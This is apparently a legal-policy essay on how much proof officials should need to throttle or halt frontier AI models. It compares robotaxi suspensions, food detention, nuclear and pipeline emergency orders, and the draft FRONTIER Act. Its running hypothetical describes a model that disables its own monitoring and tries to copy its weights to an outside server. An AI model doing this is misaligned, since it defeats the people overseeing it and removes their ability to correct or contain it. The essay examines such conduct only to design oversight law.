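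The missing footage gave the department good reason to suspend Cruise rather than cut its fleet again. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists misrepresentation as one of four grounds for the decision. A partial restriction is safe only if the regulator can trust what the company reports about the cars still on the road. An AI developer that edits its logs creates the same problem and makes a harsher order easier to justify.

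The suspension had no fixed length, and requesting a hearing would not pause it. But Cruise could continue testing with safety drivers.

### California's newer rules

The department adopted rules in April 2026 that let it limit a fleet's size, service area, speed or use in certain weather when necessary for public safety, as SFist's *Driverless Cars Will Start Getting Tickets In California Starting July 1* (2026) reports. Since July, police officers have also been able to issue notices when driverless cars break traffic laws. Companies must report the details within 72 hours, or 24 hours in serious cases, which gives the department evidence for later decisions. The department can restrict, suspend or revoke a company's permit for repeated or serious violations.

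Local emergency officials can order driverless cars to leave an area within two minutes, without proving anything about the company. This seems reasonable because the cars can drive elsewhere and the order ends with the emergency.

In November 2026, the department barred the driverless cars of Waymo, another robotaxi company, from California's freeways. Three had entered a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo said the construction zone incident caused no injuries or collisions. But CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over similar failures, and that the new incidents came after it had taken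 corrective action.

The department called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" but let the cars continue on other roads. It had stronger evidence than in August 2023, because a failure that recurs after a repair suggests the fault is still there. It also had a good reason to keep the restriction narrow. Potter (2026) notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is right, removing the cars from every street could cause more crashes than it prevented, even though they handle construction zones badly.

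### Food detention and recall

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, officers of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may detain food if they have "reason to believe" that it is adulterated or misbranded. The food cannot move for up to 20 days, or 30 if the FDA needs longer. To order a recall, the FDA must find a "reasonable probability" that the food is adulterated or has undeclared allergens, and that it will cause serious health consequences or death. It must first give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily.

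"Reasonable probability" may not require more certainty than "reason to believe". In *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), a case about ineffective defence lawyers, the U.S. Supreme Court used "reasonable probability" to mean a standard lower than "more likely than not". Recalling food is harder to justify than detaining it mainly because a recall requires a threat to health, while a misleading label can be enough for detention.

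Congress changed both the trigger and the standard of proof for detaining food in 2011. Officers previously needed "credible evidence or information" that a food threatened serious harm or death. They now need only a reason to believe that it breaks the rules.

The owner of detained food can appeal, and the FDA then has five days to offer a hearing and confirm the order. If it misses the deadline, the detention ends. The AI Kill Switch Act also sets a five-day period, but the order stays in force if the secretary doesn't reply, so an official with weak evidence could keep a system shut down by not replying. Ending the order automatically might be too dangerous for some AI systems, since one missed deadline could put a faulty model back online. As a compromise, a missed deadline could reduce the shutdown to a milder restriction that disables only the disputed function until the secretary replies.

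### Are reasonable grounds the right standard?

The FDA's rule for detention suggests that "reasonable grounds to believe" would suit AI restrictions that officials can easily reverse. The decision formula suggests a lower standard. On average, judges put probable cause, which is nearly equivalent to reasonable grounds, at a probability of 45 to 50 per cent. A threshold of 45 per cent makes sense only if a needless restriction does about 82 per cent as much harm as a needed one averts. Few mild restrictions do that much harm, and in the earlier invented example, throttling was worthwhile once the probability reached 1.4 per cent.

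There is still a good case for requiring reasonable grounds, because the official can usually get better evidence before she restricts anything. If reasonable suspicion is enough for an inspection, the higher standard only delays a restriction until she has looked at the records. In the whistleblower example, the missing test plan raised her estimate from 40 per cent, slightly below the judges' averages for probable cause, to 86 per cent. The standard also gives some protection against abuse, since an official could punish a company with a rate limit and attract much less publicity than she would with a shutdown.

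The expected loss from delay depends on how fast the harm accumulates. Suppose that throttling a faulty model would avert a net loss of 1.4 units a day. If the probability of a fault is 40 per cent, the expected loss from waiting five days for the records is 2.8 units, which may be acceptable. If throttling would avert 140 units a day, the expected loss is 280. In such cases, a statute could allow a narrow restriction for a few days on reasonable suspicion, and require reasonable grounds to extend it.

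The 86 per cent is the probability that something happened in the past. To restrict the model now, the official should have reasonable grounds to believe that it has a fault that could still cause serious harm, and that the restriction would reduce that harm. She could rely on laboratory results for this, which she could not do under the AI Kill Switch Act. The freeway ban meets the second requirement because Waymo's cars had failed on freeways. A cap on customers' requests would not meet it if the concern were that the model interferes with its own monitoring.

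Reasonable grounds may not be enough if the restriction does permanent damage. If the FDA detains lettuce for 20 days, it will have spoiled by the time it is released. Similarly, a small developer may lose its customers during a month of slow service and not get them back.

### When a restriction amounts to a halt

If a restriction needs less proof than a halt, officials have a reason to describe a halt as a restriction. A restriction can also become a halt by accident, as the June order on Anthropic's foreign users did. Before issuing an order, an official should ask the developer how it would comply.

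Some dangers also make mild throttling nearly useless. Halving a robotaxi fleet should roughly halve its crashes, other things being equal. But if one success is enough for disaster, such as a model copying its weights to an outside server, the number of attempts matters less. If each of $n$ sessions independently has a probability $q$ of disaster, the probability of at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

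If an AI system runs 10,000 sessions and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, a disaster is almost certain. Halving the number of sessions still leaves a 99.3 per cent chance, and cutting it to 100, which removes 99 per cent of the service, leaves about 9.5 per cent. If the chance per session is one in a million, halving the sessions roughly halves the overall risk, from about 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. An official who proposes throttling therefore needs some estimate of the risk per session. If only a near-total cut would help, she should have to meet the standard for a halt.

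The same order can also affect users very differently. A student may not mind waiting a minute for an answer, but an emergency service that routes calls can't use a model that slow. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), losing freeway access could change the routes, length and cost of rides. Passengers on short trips may hardly notice, but the service could become useless for some longer trips. Cruise's suspension stopped its driverless service altogether, although its engineers could still test cars with safety drivers.

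A law could treat an order as a halt if the developer can comply only by switching the system off, or if most existing users can no longer do what they were using it for. This would be better than setting a percentage, such as counting any order that removes more than 90 per cent of a model's use as a halt. A percentage would be easy to apply, but officials could stay below it by ordering cuts of 89 per cent, and the emergency service might lose all use of the model from a much smaller cut.

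Officials should also consider the combined effect of a new order and earlier ones, because each might look mild if a court reviewed it alone. If one order halves a model's speed, another excludes half its users and a third disables a function that accounts for half of the remaining use, only about an eighth of the original service is left.

In the engineer's case, the official could order the company to block the model from sending commands to the servers that run its monitoring. If the company has a separate control for those servers, hardly any customers will notice. But the company may say that the model does all its work through the same software tool, so blocking the commands would stop it from working at all. Every developer would have a reason to say this, so the official should have inspectors check, which they could probably do within a few days. If the company is right, the order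 would amount to a halt, and the official would need the proof that a halt requires.

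## Can a halt come first and the proof later?

Suppose the inspectors find that the company is right, and only a halt would block the commands. Collecting the proof needed for a halt may take weeks. If the model copies its weights to an outside server in the meantime, the proof will come too late to help.

Legislators in other fields have dealt with this problem by splitting the decision in two. An official first issues a provisional order on preliminary grounds. The order takes effect at once and lapses unless somebody confirms it. A longer order requires stronger proof.

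### How long should the first order last?

In the earlier invented example, the threshold for a halt fell from 26.5 to 3.8 per cent if the halt lasted only ten days and inspectors used that time to look for the flaw. If they need 45 days instead, at an extra cost of 1 unit a day and with the same 250 units at stake if the flaw exists, the threshold is $45/(45+250)$, or 15.3 per cent. A weak standard for the first order is therefore much easier to defend when that order is short.

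These figures hold only if someone investigates during the halt. An official who issues a 45-day order and sends nobody to test the model will know no more on the last day than on the first. An automatic end date gives her a reason to investigate, because she loses the order if she finds nothing, whereas an open-ended order lets her keep the model off without investigating.

The person who signed the first order may also be a poor judge of whether to extend it. Having shut down a popular product, she would be embarrassed to discover that the danger was never real. It would be better for somebody else to decide.

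### When the US Constitution lets officials act first

Under the US Constitution, the federal government must normally give a company notice and a hearing before depriving it of property. The usual test for exceptions comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials reviewed George Eldridge's medical reports, decided that he was no longer disabled and stopped his disability benefits. They let him reply in writing, but he wanted an in-person hearing before the payments stopped. The Supreme Court ruled that the hearing could come afterwards.

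The Court weighed how much the decision would hurt Eldridge, how likely the existing procedure was to cause a mistake that a better one would prevent, and what the better procedure would cost the government. He lost partly because his case depended on routine medical reports, which a hearing would seldom correct. He could also recover the missed payments if he won later.

An AI developer would have a stronger claim on both points. Evidence about a new model is not routine, as the dispute over Anthropic's jailbreak showed, and the company might never win back lost customers. But the government's interest would also be much greater than avoiding the expense of extra hearings. If officials have good reason to fear an attack within days, *Mathews* probably allows a short halt first. The case for making the developer wait a month for a hearing is much weaker.

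Officials have sometimes acted before proving their case even when the danger was modest. In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), the FDA had seized a food supplement eleven times because it thought the sellers' booklet was misleading. The agency needed only probable cause to bring several seizures at once, and it did not hear the sellers before deciding. The Supreme Court upheld this procedure because a judge would eventually hear the case against the seized goods. Justice Jackson dissented, objecting that the majority had passed over the serious question of whether the agency had brought so many cases to harass the company.

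*FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) comes closer to a two-stage order. After a grand jury indicted James Mallen, the president of an Iowa bank, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation suspended him without a hearing. The statute gave the agency up to 90 days to hold a hearing and decide. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed this, partly because the grand jury was independent of the regulator and had already found probable cause. The Court warned that a delay could become too long, depending on the harm it did, the reason for it and the chance that the first decision was wrong.

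An AI regulator has no grand jury to confirm its suspicions, but an outside laboratory could serve a similar purpose by reproducing the fault before the regulator orders a halt. This would make a delayed hearing easier to defend in court.

### Three laws with a rising standard

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors, can make an order take effect immediately if public health or safety requires it. The licensee may at once ask a hearing officer or panel to lift the immediate effect by arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The commission's staff must then show adequate evidence, meaning reliable facts that would lead a careful person to believe that the charges are true and the order is necessary. At the later full hearing, the staff must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence.

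The requirement to justify the urgency separately would be useful in AI cases, because proof that a model disabled its monitoring last month would establish the charge but not the need for an immediate halt.

California's gun-violence restraining orders, which bar a person from having firearms, use three standards of proof. A police officer can get an emergency order if a judge finds "reasonable cause to believe" that the person is an immediate and present danger. A judge can also issue a temporary order on a written petition, without hearing the other side, if there is a "substantial likelihood" of significant danger in the near future. Both orders last up to 21 days. After a hearing, the judge needs clear and convincing evidence to issue an order for one to five years.

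Either an emergency order or a temporary order can lead to the same hearing, so only one is needed. California applies its weakest standard of proof only to the most urgent dangers, which keeps officers from using it for distant ones. For all three orders, the judge must also find that milder measures have failed or would not be enough. An AI official in the same position would have to explain why throttling the system would not be enough.

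The United Kingdom's law on freezing suspected terrorists' assets raised the standard of proof much less between its two stages. In *Ahmed v HM Treasury* (2010), the UK Supreme Court struck down a system that let the Treasury, the finance ministry, freeze assets on reasonable suspicion, because Parliament had never clearly authorised it. Parliament responded with the Terrorist Asset-Freezing etc. Act 2010, which let the Treasury freeze a person's assets for 30 days if it reasonably suspected that they were involved in terrorism, and for a renewable year if it reasonably believed that they were. The Treasury could not issue a second 30-day freeze on substantially the same evidence.

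Reasonable belief is still a low standard for freezing someone's assets for a year, and ministers rather than judges made both decisions. The law that replaced the 2010 Act removed even this small step, so ministers can freeze assets on reasonable suspicion with no 30-day limit.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill, would create a two-stage procedure for AI. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. One of its sponsors pressed in August for a September committee session on the bill, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

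The July text is best read as a draft. Trahan has since been rewriting it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she published a summary of a new version on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The bill will expire with the current Congress in January unless it passes first. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain under a Republican president (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

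The proposal would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a developer's training, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

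The secretary can issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination" that such a risk exists. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem first. If the secretary decides there is no time, the order must come with written reasons for skipping this step, and the developer promptly gets its chance to fix the problem afterwards. The order lasts at most 45 days.

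A final order requires a written "finding" of the same risk. It lasts up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time.

Every order must describe the restrictions, the conditions for lifting them and the conduct that creates the risk. If the developer could remove the danger, the order must describe how. These requirements would have helped Anthropic, whose first letter from Commerce applied "until further notice".

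An order also covers modified versions of the model and, unless the secretary provides otherwise, later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. This prevents a developer from rereleasing a dangerous model under a new name. But an order based on preliminary evidence about one system can then block much of a company's future work, which makes a mistaken order more harmful.

### How soon is imminent?

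The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk only as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This describes when the risk exists, not when the harm will happen. If a model released today creates a foreseeable risk of an attack in three years, the risk is arguably present already, and on that reading "imminent" hardly limits the secretary.

US pipeline law has a better definition. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration can issue emergency orders, without prior notice or a hearing, over an "imminent hazard". A hazard is imminent when it creates a substantial likelihood that death, serious injury or substantial damage may occur before a formal proceeding to reduce the risk could reasonably be expected to finish.

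Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has 10 days to request a hearing and the secretary has another 30 to decide. If the bill used the pipeline definition, the secretary would have to show that serious harm may occur within that time, about six weeks. An attack three years away would not qualify, so officials would have to hear the developer before acting.

For AI, the legal definition should also cover a danger that officials could no longer prevent by the time a proceeding ended. If a model is about to copy its weights to servers that nobody can trace, for example, the last chance to prevent deaths may be tomorrow, even if the deaths would come a year later.

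The pipeline wording also has a weakness. It refers to a "substantial likelihood" that harm "may occur", and because both phrases express uncertainty, a developer and a regulator could easily disagree about how probable the harm has to be. But the pipeline law limits an emergency order to what is necessary to reduce the hazard. The AI bill does something similar less directly, by requiring the secretary to lift any part of an order no longer needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk.

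### The final order has no higher standard

At the hearing on a provisional order, the secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. This is the only standard of proof in section 8, and the bill does not define it. A judge would probably borrow the term's meaning from nuclear regulation, where it is close to probable cause.

The evidence must support the order itself. In the whistleblower example, the official was 86 per cent sure that the model had issued the commands, but that would not be enough to show a foreseeable risk of killing 50 people.

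A final order requires more formal steps. The secretary must set out the facts and main reasons in writing, and can issue the order only after deciding any hearing the developer requested, or after the 10 days for requesting one have passed. The secretary must also prepare a technical assessment using only methods the department has already published, so no assessment is required if it has published none.

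None of this determines how sure the secretary must be. The table compares the bill with the three older laws.

| Law | Standard for the first order | Length | Standard for the longer order | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear orders | Adequate evidence, if the licensee objects | Until the full hearing is decided | Preponderance of the evidence | Depends on the order |
| California gun orders | Reasonable cause or substantial likelihood | 21 days | Clear and convincing evidence | 1 to 5 years |
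| UK asset freezing, 2010 | Reasonable suspicion | 30 days | Reasonable belief | 1 year, renewable |
| FRONTIER Act | None stated; adequate evidence at a hearing | 45 days | None stated | 90 days, renewable |

A developer could argue that a "finding" requires more certainty than a "preliminary determination", since Congress would otherwise have had no reason to use two terms. It could add that preponderance of the evidence is the normal standard in civil cases. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court applied that standard to formal agency hearings where Congress had not chosen another.

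The government would reply that the bill does not require a formal hearing of that kind before a final order. It could also argue that the drafters would have named a demanding standard for halts if they had wanted one, since section 5 requires clear and convincing evidence in lawsuits accusing independent safety verifiers of wilful misconduct. Either side might win, and a developer should not have to sue to find out how much proof the government needs.

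Federal contracting rules support the developer's view of how the law should work. An agency can temporarily suspend a contractor on adequate evidence of misconduct, but if the facts are in dispute, it generally needs a preponderance of the evidence to bar the contractor from new contracts for longer. The nuclear commission also requires adequate evidence first and a preponderance later. The FRONTIER Act uses the adequate evidence standard but doesn't include the later preponderance requirement.

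Congress could correct this by requiring a preponderance of the evidence for every final order. The secretary would then have to prove that the model more likely than not presents a foreseeable and material risk of disaster, but would still not have to prove that a disaster is likely.

### A contested order, day by day

Suppose the secretary has logs showing that the engineer's model disabled its monitoring, and results from a laboratory test in which the model tried to copy its weights to another server. The secretary halts the model without notice. The developer contests everything, and both sides use nearly all the time they have.

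| Day | What happens | Proof required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect on delivery | Preliminary determination |
| 3 | Congress must have a copy by now | None |
| 10 | The developer requests a hearing on the last possible day | None |
| 40 | The secretary decides after the hearing | Adequate evidence |
| 44 | The secretary issues a final order | Written finding, no standard stated |
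| 45 | The developer sues | None |
| 55 | The court must have set a schedule by now | None |
| 134 | The final order lapses unless the secretary renews it | New finding, no standard stated |

The developer can speed this up by asking for a hearing early. If it asks on day 1, the secretary must decide by day 31, and the provisional order ends a week after the decision unless a final order replaces it. If it never asks, the secretary can issue a final order as soon as the 10 days have passed, and the developer loses its only guaranteed chance to make the government produce its evidence at a hearing.

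A secretary who misses the deadline on day 40 can still decide a few days late. But there can be no final order without a decision, and the provisional order lapses on day 45. The secretary cannot then issue another provisional order on the same facts. This rule is much better than the AI Kill Switch Act's, under which the secretary's silence keeps an order in force.

The hearing has two weaknesses. The secretary appoints the hearing officer and makes the final determination, so the official who ordered the halt also judges whether the evidence for it was adequate. The bill also implies that a hearing can set an order aside, but does not expressly require this when the evidence falls short. A provision ending the order immediately in that case would remove the doubt.

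The duty to disclose everything the secretary relied on may also be hard to apply. If the best evidence came from a spy in a foreign laboratory, the government might rather lose the hearing than show it to the developer. The bill allows a classified annex for Congress but has no similar provision for the hearing. Lawyers with security clearances could examine this evidence for the developer, but they could not discuss all of it with their client.

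A report from an outside expert could let the government rely less on secret evidence. Trahan's office explains in its *Section-by-Section Summary* that the largest developers would have to hire licensed verifiers, who would have access to their records at any time. A verifier who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. Such a report would be fairly convincing, because a verifier has little reason to accuse a paying client falsely. It could serve the same purpose as the indictment in *Mallen*, but the secretary can also act without a verifier's report.

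### Why no judge can intervene at first

Except on certain constitutional grounds, courts cannot review or block the provisional order until the secretary issues a final one. In the timeline, the developer therefore waits 44 days before it can ask a judge to consider the evidence.

The usual reason for such a rule is that a hurried judge might put a dangerous model back online. The judge would have to assess unfamiliar technical evidence within hours, and a mistake could be impossible to reverse if the model's weights escaped. That risk may justify keeping a developer's product offline for a few weeks.

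But the rule also lets officials avoid judicial review. If the secretary halts a model for 45 days and then lets the order lapse, there is no final order, so the developer has no ordinary way to challenge the evidence in court. Commerce kept Anthropic's Fable 5 under export controls for 18 days in June. Under section 8, a halt of that length could end before the developer got a hearing decision. Anthropic would at least have received the preliminary basis for the order in writing, which Commerce's letter did not provide in any detail.

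The exception for constitutional claims may not help much. It covers claims that section 8, or the secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. It might not cover a developer who accepts the law but says the secretary used it to punish criticism of the government. Congress should expressly allow this claim from the first day.

A review by a judge within a few days would deal with most of these problems. The judge could ask only whether the government's file contains adequate evidence, much as a magistrate does with a warrant application. The halt would continue during the review, and the judge could examine secret material in private.

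After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must handle the case as quickly as possible. The halt continues unless the court decides otherwise. The judge can overturn the order if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious" or otherwise unlawful. To decide this, the judge mostly checks whether the secretary considered the important evidence and gave sensible reasons. The judge may therefore uphold a sensibly reasoned order even if the secretary was only 30 per cent sure of the danger.

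### Can officials avoid section 8?

The bill would make section 8 the "exclusive means" for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an order that used another law for that purpose. Without this clause, officials could avoid section 8's hearing and time limits by using a looser law.

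But the clause depends on the reason for the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic cited foreign military intelligence, not an imminent catastrophe. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force, he could have sent the same letter under the export rules, and Anthropic would have had to show that a catastrophic risk was a substantial part of his real reason. Courts are reluctant to examine officials' motives in national security cases.

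A broader clause would cover any federal order that effectively halts a frontier model because of what the model can do. The government would object that it sometimes has to stop an export for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, such as a sanction against a particular buyer. This seems fair, but an exception for named buyers would address it. An order that excludes every foreign user, as Lutnick's did, should have to follow the procedure for a halt.

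The exclusivity clause could also conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act. If Congress passed both bills, an order under the AI Kill Switch Act that relied on an imminent catastrophic risk might be unenforceable unless Congress added an express reference to section 8.

### How renewals can make a halt permanent

The secretary can renew a final order any number of times. If the first order begins on day 44, three renewals keep the model off until day 404. Each renewal requires a new written finding based on the facts at that time, but not a new hearing. The developer's only hearing takes place in the first six weeks, on whether adequate evidence supports a temporary order.

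A written finding does little to restrain an official who has already made up her mind. Under pipeline law, for example, an emergency order lapses if the agency has not decided a company's challenge within 30 days, unless the agency determines in writing that the hazard still exists. An agency that believed in the hazard when it issued the order will probably still believe in it at the deadline.

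A halted model also produces little new evidence. The secretary can reasonably attribute the absence of further incidents to the halt itself. If the order covers internal use, the developer may be unable to run the tests that would show a repair had worked. The bill lets the secretary limit an order to particular uses, so an order could allow testing in a sealed environment. Congress should require orders to allow such testing by default, except where even a sealed test would be too dangerous.

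The developer can apply to have the order lifted, and the secretary must answer within 14 days. The secretary must lift the order if the developer has met the order's conditions or the imminent risk has passed. After one refusal, though, the secretary can summarily reject another application that does not rely substantially on new facts, which a developer will have trouble finding if it cannot run its model.

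Renewals can also hide the total cost of a halt. In the invented example, each 90-day period costs an extra 90 units if the system is safe. Suppose a repair takes 404 days, and a shorter halt would avert nothing because the flawed model would go back online. An official who knew this at the start should have ordered the halt only above a probability of $404/(404+250)$, or about 62 per cent. If she considered only the first 90 days and assumed a halt of that length would avert the whole loss, she would have set the threshold at 26.5 per cent.

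A long halt can still be right. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down at once after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty. The plant stayed shut for about two years while the company replaced managers and retrained staff. Letting it restart after 45 days just because the first order had expired would have been foolish.

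The government should have to prove more as the months pass, however, because it has had more time to investigate and the developer has lost more. Congress could keep the adequate-evidence standard for the first 45 days, require a preponderance of the evidence for the first final order, and give the developer a new hearing before an independent judge at every renewal. Congress would also have to decide how many renewals to allow before the government must meet the standard for a lasting halt.

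## Should a lasting halt need clear and convincing evidence?

In *Addington*, the U.S. Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence before a state could confine someone indefinitely. A developer facing a lasting halt, whether through one order or repeated renewals, would want the same protection.

### The argument from *Santosky v. Kramer*

The developer's lawyers would probably rely most on *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982). New York officials had placed three of John and Annie Santosky's children in foster care and asked a court to end the couple's parental rights for good. State law allowed this if a "fair preponderance of the evidence" showed permanent neglect. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Constitution requires at least clear and convincing evidence.

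Under a preponderance standard, the two sides bear the risk of a wrong decision about equally. The majority thought the state should bear more of that risk. Parents who lost wrongly could not get their children back, while a state that lost could gather more evidence and try again. The state could also spend far more than the parents, and its own caseworkers had produced much of the evidence. Neglect was also vague enough that a judge's personal values could influence the result.

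Some of this reasoning applies to AI. A developer may never win back its customers after a wrongful halt, whereas the government, if it loses, can return to court with new test results. A trigger such as "unacceptable risk" is at least as vague as neglect. But the largest developers employ far more AI specialists than any regulator, and they hold most of the evidence about their own models. A start-up or a university laboratory would be much closer to the Santoskys' position.

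The Santosky children were already in foster care, so a decision not to end their parents' rights did not send them home, an outcome the Court called an "uneasy status quo". Demanding more proof adds fairly little risk when the people at risk stay protected in the meantime. The public likewise keeps much of its protection if a judge refuses a lasting halt but the model stays cut off from the internet. A mistaken refusal could do far more harm if the model goes straight back into full service.

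### What the Court has accepted for businesses

*Steadman v. SEC* (1981) is the government's best reply. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that Charles Steadman, a mutual fund manager, had committed fraud and other violations, and permanently barred him from working with investment advisers or mutual fund companies. He argued that such a severe sanction needed clear and convincing evidence, especially because the proof of his intent was circumstantial. Seven of the nine justices held that a preponderance of the evidence was enough.

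That decision interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how US agencies work, so it did not settle what the Constitution requires. The Court came closer to a general rule two years later in *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston*, a securities fraud lawsuit. It said it had required clear and convincing evidence where "particularly important individual interests or rights" were at stake, such as parental rights, and had allowed even severe civil sanctions on a preponderance in other cases. Losing a commercial product almost certainly belongs in the second group.

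State courts differ on when to require clear and convincing evidence. In 2001, Washington State's highest court required that standard before officials could revoke a doctor's licence. Ten years later, the court accepted a lower standard, preponderance of the evidence, for a home childcare licence.

A good reason to treat companies differently from people is that a company can spread a loss among its investors and the government can repay much of it, whereas nobody can give back years of confinement. A halt also hurts individuals, such as the patients of a hospital that relies on the model. That is a reason to count their losses when setting the standard, but it does not give the developer a parent's rights.

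*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study that favours restricting dangerous models, calls the due-process concerns about a system of government approval negligible. It advises regulators to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A developer whose model is already lawfully on the market would have a stronger due-process claim than one still waiting for permission, so the study's conclusion does not fully apply to halts.

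### Would officials have to wait for the disaster?

The most worrying objection to requiring clear and convincing evidence is that such evidence may not exist until a catastrophe has happened. The strength of this objection depends on where further evidence would come from.

A preponderance of the evidence corresponds to odds of just over 1 to 1. Judges associate clear and convincing evidence with a probability of 75 per cent, or odds of 3 to 1. One further result that is three times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe would be enough to move from the lower standard to the higher one. If a laboratory can produce such a result within a week, the higher standard delays a lasting halt by a week, and a provisional order can keep the model off in the meantime. But if the evidence can come only from real incidents, officials may have to wait for an incident before they can meet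 the higher standard.

The wording of the trigger also matters. Suppose again that a model disables its monitoring in 300 of 1,000 laboratory runs. This is clear and convincing evidence that the model tends to do this, and it might be enough to show a material risk, but it falls far short of proving that the model will kill anyone. So a legislator who insists on the higher standard should at least apply it to a present fault in the system rather than to a forecast of disaster.

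This does not help when the experts disagree. Half of them may think a fault could lead to disaster and half may not, and another year of testing might not change many minds. An official who listened to both groups would keep estimating the chance that the fault could lead to disaster at about 50 per cent. Forecasts about frontier AI also have a much shorter record than the psychiatric predictions that the justices doubted in *Addington*, so even the middle standard might be impossible to meet.

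On the other hand, a preponderance standard would allow many mistaken halts. If officials' estimates are accurate and they halt models whenever the probability of danger passes 50 per cent, up to half of the halts in the closest cases will be needless. Because there are so few frontier developers, two or three mistaken permanent halts could remove much of the industry.

### ARI's 72-hour order

The August 2026 blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would bring in a judge much earlier than the FRONTIER Act does. Under the plan, a few senior officials named in the statute could order a developer to stop developing, using or releasing a model, or to recall one already in service. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, but would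 lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period.

To uphold the order, the court would need "substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm". In administrative law, substantial evidence is normally a standard for reviewing an agency's findings, and it is less demanding than the phrase suggests in ordinary English. In *Consolo v. Federal Maritime Commission* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court described it as "something less than the weight of the evidence" and said that a court can uphold an agency's finding even if the same evidence would support the opposite conclusion.

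The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to base orders after formal hearings on "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence". In *Steadman*, the Court read those words as setting a standard of proof, and concluded from the legislative history that the standard was a preponderance. The same phrase can therefore require a probability above 50 per cent when a judge is making a decision, but allow a lower one when a judge is reviewing a decision already made.

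ARI's judge could have either role. Suppose two credible laboratories report that a model will soon help someone cause severe harm, three equally credible ones disagree, and the judge puts the probability at 40 per cent. The judge will extend the halt if the test is only whether a sensible official could have believed the first two laboratories, but will end it if he or she must decide the question personally, with *Steadman* as a guide.

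The blueprint is not statutory text, and ARI acknowledges that the exact wording will matter. The blueprint could remove this ambiguity by requiring the government to prove the danger to the court by a preponderance of the evidence. It should also specify how long an extended order may last, because a court needs less proof to approve a two-week extension than to approve what is in effect a permanent halt.

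The trigger covers only severe harm that is present or imminent, so a laboratory finding that a model could cause harm next year might not count. But ARI also wants developers to specify in their own safety frameworks when they must stop, and suggests that a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate should lead to a halt until somebody resolves it. A long technical dispute could then keep a model off without proof of any imminent harm, so a halt on that basis would also need a time limit.

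### Would free-speech law require more?

A developer might also argue that a halt suppresses speech. US courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech before it happens. In 1971, the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such an order. Justice Stewart, in a concurring opinion, would have required proof that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, and "surely" is a stricter test than clear and convincing evidence.

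Most halts would probably not face that test. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with each other, and the text that people produce with a model. They doubt it protects the weights, which are instructions to a machine. The Supreme Court has not decided these questions, but lower courts have often upheld restrictions on software because of what it does, including restrictions on files that help people make untraceable guns. An order to stop a model from interfering with its own monitoring also restricts software because of what it does.

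The case is harder if officials halt a model because of what it tells people, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. A court might treat that order as a restriction on the content of speech. The government would then have to show that the order serves a compelling interest and is closely tailored to it. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without requiring proof that the groups in the case were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that preventing a speculative future harm can be a compelling interest, although they expect judges to find AI-assisted bioweapons more convincing than a loss of human control. Courts would then mainly require officials to narrow the order, rather than to show a higher probability of harm.

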